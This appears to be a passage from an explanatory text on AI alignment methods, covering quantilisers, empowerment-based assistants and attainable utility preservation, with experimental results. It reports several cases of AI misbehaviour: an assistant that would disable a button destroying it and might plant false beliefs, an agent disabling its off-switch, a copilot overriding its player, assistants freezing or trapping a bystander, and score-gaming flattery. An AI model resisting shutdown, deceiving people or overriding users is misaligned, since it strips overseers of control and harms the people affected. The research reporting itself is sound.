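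Like the quantiliser, best-of-10 makes no output more than ten times as likely as it is under the reference policy. But by stand-in score, its choice ranks on average at the 91st percentile of the reference policy's outputs, compared with the 95th for the quantiliser's. Taylor proved that no strategy with the same limit has a better worst-case guarantee than the quantiliser.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) sets out the conditions for this guarantee. The base distribution must have a low hidden cost on average, and there must be a limit to how far the stand-in score can underrate an output. Suppose half of the base distribution's outputs are 10 points better than their stand-in scores and the other half are 10 points worse. The average hidden cost is zero, but the 10% of outputs with the highest stand-in scores may all come from the overrated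 half. If the stand-in score can be wrong by any amount in either direction, only copying the base distribution has a guarantee.

Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of people playing as the base distribution. On all three, the quantilisers beat a system that maximised the stand-in score. A quantiliser using the top 1% was much better at controlling the robot Hopper than plain imitation of the recordings, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee. The learners had only a sample of human play and imitated it imperfectly, which the theory does not allow for.

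Taylor also showed that quantilisers can behave poorly when they make repeated decisions. If a system samples from the top 10% at each of three steps, it can make a particular sequence of actions 1,000 times as likely as it would be without that selection. The engineer can avoid this by ranking whole sequences, but good examples of long sequences are harder to collect.

Quantilisers protect best against errors that are rare in the base distribution, and flattery may not be rare. If a tenth of a chatbot's ordinary answers flatter the user and those answers get better thumbs ratings, the top 10% could consist entirely of flattery. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through a similar problem with five possible outputs. When the stand-in score overrated an output that was already common, even a method that strictly limited change cut the average true score from 0.31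 to 0.04.

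## Assisting people without modelling what they want

An assistant can also help people without asking for judgements or estimating a score, by increasing their power to bring about whatever outcomes they want. For example, a robot that clears boxes from a corridor helps everyone who needs to pass, wherever they are going. The surrogate target is empowerment, a measure of this power that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. The essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* argues for empowerment with examples such as money, which gives a person more options, and social status, which gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates.

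### Measuring control in bits

Empowerment is the mutual information between a person's actions and later states of the world:

empowerment = uncertainty about the later state − uncertainty that remains once the action is known

Empowerment is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. Suppose a person in a hall can stay, try the left door or try the right door, and does each equally often. If both doors open, the person ends up in one of three places, an uncertainty of log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. Knowing the action removes all of that uncertainty, so empowerment is 1.58 bits. If a box blocks the left door, trying that door leaves the person in the hall, so they end up there two-thirds of the time and empowerment falls to 0.92 bits. An assistant that moves the box therefore raises the person's empowerment by 0.66 bits.

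Variety in where the person ends up counts towards empowerment only when the person's actions influence it. If a machine carried them to one of the three places at random, regardless of what they did, their empowerment would be zero.

The original definition calculates empowerment using whichever mix of actions makes it highest, which gives 1 bit with the left door blocked. Effective empowerment, a later version, uses the person's actual behaviour. Someone who always walks through the right door has an effective empowerment of zero even when both doors open, because their action is completely predictable.

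### The spread of random futures

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained assistants to maximise

task reward + c × the person's empowerment

The task reward covers general requirements, such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight on empowerment. On a small grid, the method estimated empowerment by simulating 1,000 random sequences of moves and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. This was too slow for training alongside a person in a continuous task, so there the method used the variance of the final positions from ten random sequences simulated from the current state. This variance is quick to compute, but randomness such as strong wind can also increase it without giving the person more control. The method assumes that such noise is small and the same everywhere.

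In the grid experiment, heavy blocks trapped a simulated person who was trying to reach a goal. The assistant could move the blocks but could not see the goal. Du and colleagues compared empowerment with goal inference, which estimates the goal from the person's moves. The table shows how often the person reached the goal in 100 trials and the average number of steps in successful trials.

| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
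|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100%, 4.1 steps | 100%, 1.9 steps |
| Infers it from two candidates, including the true goal | 100%, 4.4 | 100%, 2.6 |
| Infers it from two candidates, without the true goal | 92%, 4.5 | 55%, 3.3 |
| Infers it, with every square a candidate | 90%, 4.4 | 50%, 2.3 |
| Empowerment | 100%, 5.2 | 100%, 4.8 |
| Spread of final positions | 99%, 8.8 | 100%, 6.7 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence, so neither of them moved again. Empowerment avoided this deadlock, but the person took longer to reach the goal. Goal inference worked better when the list of candidate goals was short and correct.

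### Landing a spacecraft with a copilot

Du and colleagues then tested the spread measure on 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land between two flags. A copilot program could override the player's controls. It received the lander's motion and the player's last 20 inputs, but not the location of the landing site. Each person practised for 25 rounds and then played 50 with each of two copilots, in an order that varied between people. Training rewarded both copilots for landing at the site, and also gave one the empowerment bonus.

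Players landed successfully 33% of the time with the empowerment bonus and 17% without it. The empowerment copilot slowed and steadied the lander, which made it easier to steer. Players agreed more strongly that this copilot made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.6 on a seven-point scale). They also rated their control over the lander higher (4.7 against 3.6), but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions. Some players noticed that they had less control over the side thrusters.

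The experiment still used some feedback, because both copilots were trained with a reward that depended on whether they landed successfully. The weight c also needed tuning. When it was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a lander can reach more places from the air than after it has landed. This is another case of over-optimising a stand-in, although this one was not fitted to human ratings.

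### Learning empowerment from experience

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, estimate effective empowerment without simulating random futures. Their method, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), trains networks on records of what the person and the assistant did and which states followed. One estimate of how likely a later state is takes the person's action into account, and another leaves it out. The assistant's reward is

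log [P(later state, given the person's action) / P(later state)]

with both probabilities also depending on the current situation. If a person reaches the kitchen 80% of the time after stepping left and 40% of the time overall, a left step that leads to the kitchen earns log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Averaged over many actions and later states, this reward equals the mutual information. The assistant maximises its sum over time, so it also gains by helping the person towards places where they will have more control later.

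On the blocked grid with two blocks, ESR and Du and colleagues' method ended with similar rewards, although ESR learned more slowly. With five or more blocks, ESR did much better than Du and colleagues' method, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

A harder test used Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. The partner was a program trained to imitate human players. The table shows the average reward in three kitchens.

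| Assistant | Asymmetric kitchen | Ring-shaped kitchen | Cramped kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESR | 72.0 | 8.4 | 91.3 |
| Infers the partner's reward | 60.3 | 6.0 | 39.2 |
| Spread of random futures | 36.7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Random moves | 59.4 | 6.0 | 69.3 |

ESR beat random moves by 21% to 40%. The other two trained assistants did not clearly beat random moves in any kitchen, so the baselines were weak. Myers and colleagues did not test the method on real people. The method also requires the assistant to observe the person's actions and learn by trial and error beside them, which takes up the person's time even though they don't have to rate anything.

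### Code assistants that stop at a decision

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that suggest code. The empowerment of a programmer's action cannot exceed the action's uncertainty, so writing predictable code gives the programmer little influence over the result. The assistant should therefore write the predictable code and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

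The method, Empower, cuts an existing program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how probable the following text is. It keeps the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold, and trains the assistant to write exactly that continuation. Suppose the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 98%, 95%, 90% and 30%. Multiplying these in order gives total probabilities of 98%, 93%, 84% and 25%, so with a threshold of 80% the assistant learns to write three pieces and stop.

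This is a rough version of empowerment because it measures only how predictable the text is, not how much the text affects the finished program. For example, a variable's name can be hard to guess and still make no difference to what the program does.

On 554 competition problems, a simulated programmer produced more than twice as many correct solutions with an eight-billion-parameter assistant trained with Empower as with the strongest alternative. Ellis and colleagues also ran a double-blind study with 18 people. Each person worked on a Python problem alone for 25 minutes, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One was trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to short suggestions.

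| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Of the participants, 78% said they would enjoy using Empower more. Only 61% found its suggestions more relevant, which could be due to chance. Based on the figures, people accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the untrained model, so the benefit seems to come from fewer interruptions rather than more accepted code. These results don't measure whether people solved the problem.

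Human judgement was also used to set the threshold. The simulated tests used about 80%, but participants in a pilot study preferred a version with a threshold of about 6%, so the main study used that version. Setting one number takes far less work than training a reward model, but the predictability rule did not determine that number.

### When empowerment guarantees reward

Myers and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, empowerment sets a floor under the reward a person can expect:

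average reward ≥ (e/β) × √(effective empowerment)

Here e is about 2.718, and β measures how reliably the person chooses good actions. The reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and averaged over every goal the person might have. Empowerment is measured in nats (natural-logarithm units), each equal to about 1.44 bits. If β is 5 and empowerment is 0.25, the average reward is at least 0.27. Doubling this lower bound requires four times as much empowerment.

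The proof rests on what a person's actions reveal about their goal:

1. Over a long enough period, where a person ends up depends on their goal. Their actions therefore cannot carry more information about the distant future than about the goal.
2. Actions reveal a goal only if people with different goals act differently.
3. People act differently only to the extent that some actions serve their goals better than others. This limits the information to (β/e × average reward)².

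High empowerment is therefore possible only if people's choices earn them a substantial reward.

For step 3, the theorem assumes that people choose an action with probability proportional to exp(β × its value), where the value is the total reward that the action leads to. For two actions, this is the logistic link of the Bradley–Terry model, applied to actions instead of outputs. With β = 5, a person picks the better of two actions about 92% of the time if its value is higher by 0.5. The method's guarantee depends on this assumption, although the method does not use the formula. Someone who misunderstands what a button does, for example, could have a lot of influence over the future and still get little of what they want.

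Step 1 depends on how far ahead the assistant looks. The theorem holds if the assistant gives enough weight to the distant future, but it does not specify how much is enough. In the experiments, about two-thirds of the weight fell on the next ten time steps. The proof also assumes that a person can eventually reach every state and that the distant future does not depend on the starting point. These assumptions rule out irreversible events.

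Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only a minimum reward. An assistant could raise empowerment, and with it this minimum, while the person's actual reward falls from well above the minimum to just above it.

### What fails when most people want the same thing

The theorem also assumes that goals are spread evenly over all states. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) makes a similar assumption when it links a language-model agent's own empowerment to its expected reward.

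Suppose an assistant has time to unlock either the kitchen or a corridor with four storerooms. A person whose goal is behind a locked door stays in the hall.

| People's goals | Kitchen unlocked | Storerooms unlocked |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over the five rooms | 0.72 bits, 20% reach their goal | 2.32 bits, 80% reach their goal |
| 90% kitchen, 2.5% each storeroom | 0.47 bits, 90% reach their goal | 0.67 bits, 10% reach their goal |
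| All kitchen | 0 bits, 100% reach their goal | 0 bits, none reach their goal |

When people's goals are spread evenly, more empowerment means that more people reach them. When 90% of people want the kitchen, empowerment favours the storerooms, even though it is calculated from people's actual behaviour. When everyone wants the kitchen, opening either door does not increase empowerment, so the assistant has no reason to open one.

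Myers and colleagues say that when some goals are more likely than others, the method needs a correction term that favours the states people are more likely to want. Calculating this term requires some knowledge of what people want, which the method was meant to avoid. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, suggest a compromise in which the assistant starts by treating all possible goals alike and gradually learns which are more likely.

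### Too many options, and choices that close off others

An assistant that maximises the original measure would offer as many distinct options as possible, even if they overwhelmed the person. Heitzig and Potham instead measure how reliably a person can reach each possible goal:

power = log₂ of the sum, over all goals, of (chance of reaching the goal)²

The chance of reaching a goal is lower for goals that take longer. Squaring this chance makes a few dependable options count for more than many doubtful ones. Suppose a diner picks the dish they want about seven times as often as any other given dish. They get the dish they want 13% of the time from a menu of 50, and 60% of the time from a menu of six. The best menu under this measure has about six dishes. But six dishes that nobody likes count as much as six good ones, so the measure handles excess options better than unwanted ones. It also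 needs a model of how people behave when pursuing a given goal.

Some goals require giving up other options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. An assistant that maximised the parents' empowerment might discourage them from having the child. It might also urge people to save money and never spend it. Giving more weight to the near future reduces the pressure to save, but someone has to decide how much weight matches the person's own patience.

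Heitzig and Potham reply that their assistant would delay an irreversible choice only briefly. In one of their examples, where a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time, the assistant asks for confirmation once and then obeys, because refusing forever would make the goal unreachable. However, the same reasoning leads the assistant to protect itself. In most of the cases they analysed, it would let a person pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help. They also expect that it might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them coordinate. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

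### Power gained at a bystander's expense

An assistant that empowers one person can take power from another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to help one simulated user on a grid of 25 squares that also held a bystander. They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each level of ability. The table shows how often the bystander had less empowerment than it did with an assistant that acted at random.

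| What the assistant can do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on that goal. In another, it left the bystander shut in a corner because freeing them would not have helped the user. The rates measure how often the bystander lost power, not how much. In every row, the bystander lost power at least as often under goal inference, so the problem is not specific to empowerment. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inference assistant froze the bystander because the bystander's movements interfered with the user's goal.

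One remedy is for the assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and had no significant effect in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward.

A plain sum can still justify taking everything from one person if another gains enough. Heitzig and Potham therefore give most weight to the people with the least power. In one version of their formula, the total is

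−log₂ of the sum, over all people, of 2^(−power)

This total is 0 when two people have 1 bit each. If one falls to 0 bits and the other rises to 10, the plain sum rises from 2 to 10, but this total falls slightly below 0. No gain for the second person, however large, can make up for the first person's loss.

### Preserving what the agent could achieve

Attainable utility preservation also avoids modelling what people want, but it limits an agent that already has a task. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, assume that the designer's reward may be wrong and that the agent should not make later correction impossible. The agent receives

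task reward − λ × (total change in attainable value on other goals) / (total attainable value if it does nothing)

The attainable value of a goal is how much reward the agent could earn if it pursued that goal from then on. The change is the difference in this value between acting and doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose an agent that does nothing could earn 10, 8 and 6 on three other goals. Pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner would make these figures 10, 3 and 4, a total change of 7. With λ at 0.67, the penalty is 0.67 × 7/24 = 0.20. Walking around the crate might change only one figure, by 0.5, giving a penalty of 0.01. If both routes earn a task reward of 1, the agent walks around.

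The other goals can be random, because a broken machine is a setback for many goals, probably including the unknown correct one. Turner and colleagues tested the full method on five small grid tasks, with a perfect model of the environment and 30 random goals. On four of them, the agent completed the task without causing the side effect. On the fifth, it could finish only by disabling its off-switch, and it left the switch alone. In a simpler version, five random goals were enough to avoid side effects.

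The penalty also applies to increases in what the agent could achieve. An agent that disables its off-switch gains the ability to pursue almost any goal, and an agent penalised only for decreases did disable its switch. An earlier proposal limited an agent's empowerment for similar reasons, but Turner and colleagues object that empowerment depends too much on how the agent's actions are encoded.

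*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the method on SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of living cells grow and die. The method used a single extra goal, which a network derived from random exploration. In the task with the most randomness, the agent earned 111% of the reward and caused 39% of the side effects of an agent without the penalty. On another task, the method removed only a quarter of the side effects. When the penalty was too strong, the agent stopped moving.

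Like a quantiliser, this method makes an imperfect stand-in score less dangerous but does not bring it closer to what people want. An agent that does nothing receives no penalty, so any incentive to be useful has to come from the task reward. The penalty also measures changes in what the agent can do, not in what people can do. If an assistant can move a box at any time, leaving the box where it traps a bystander may barely change the assistant's options.
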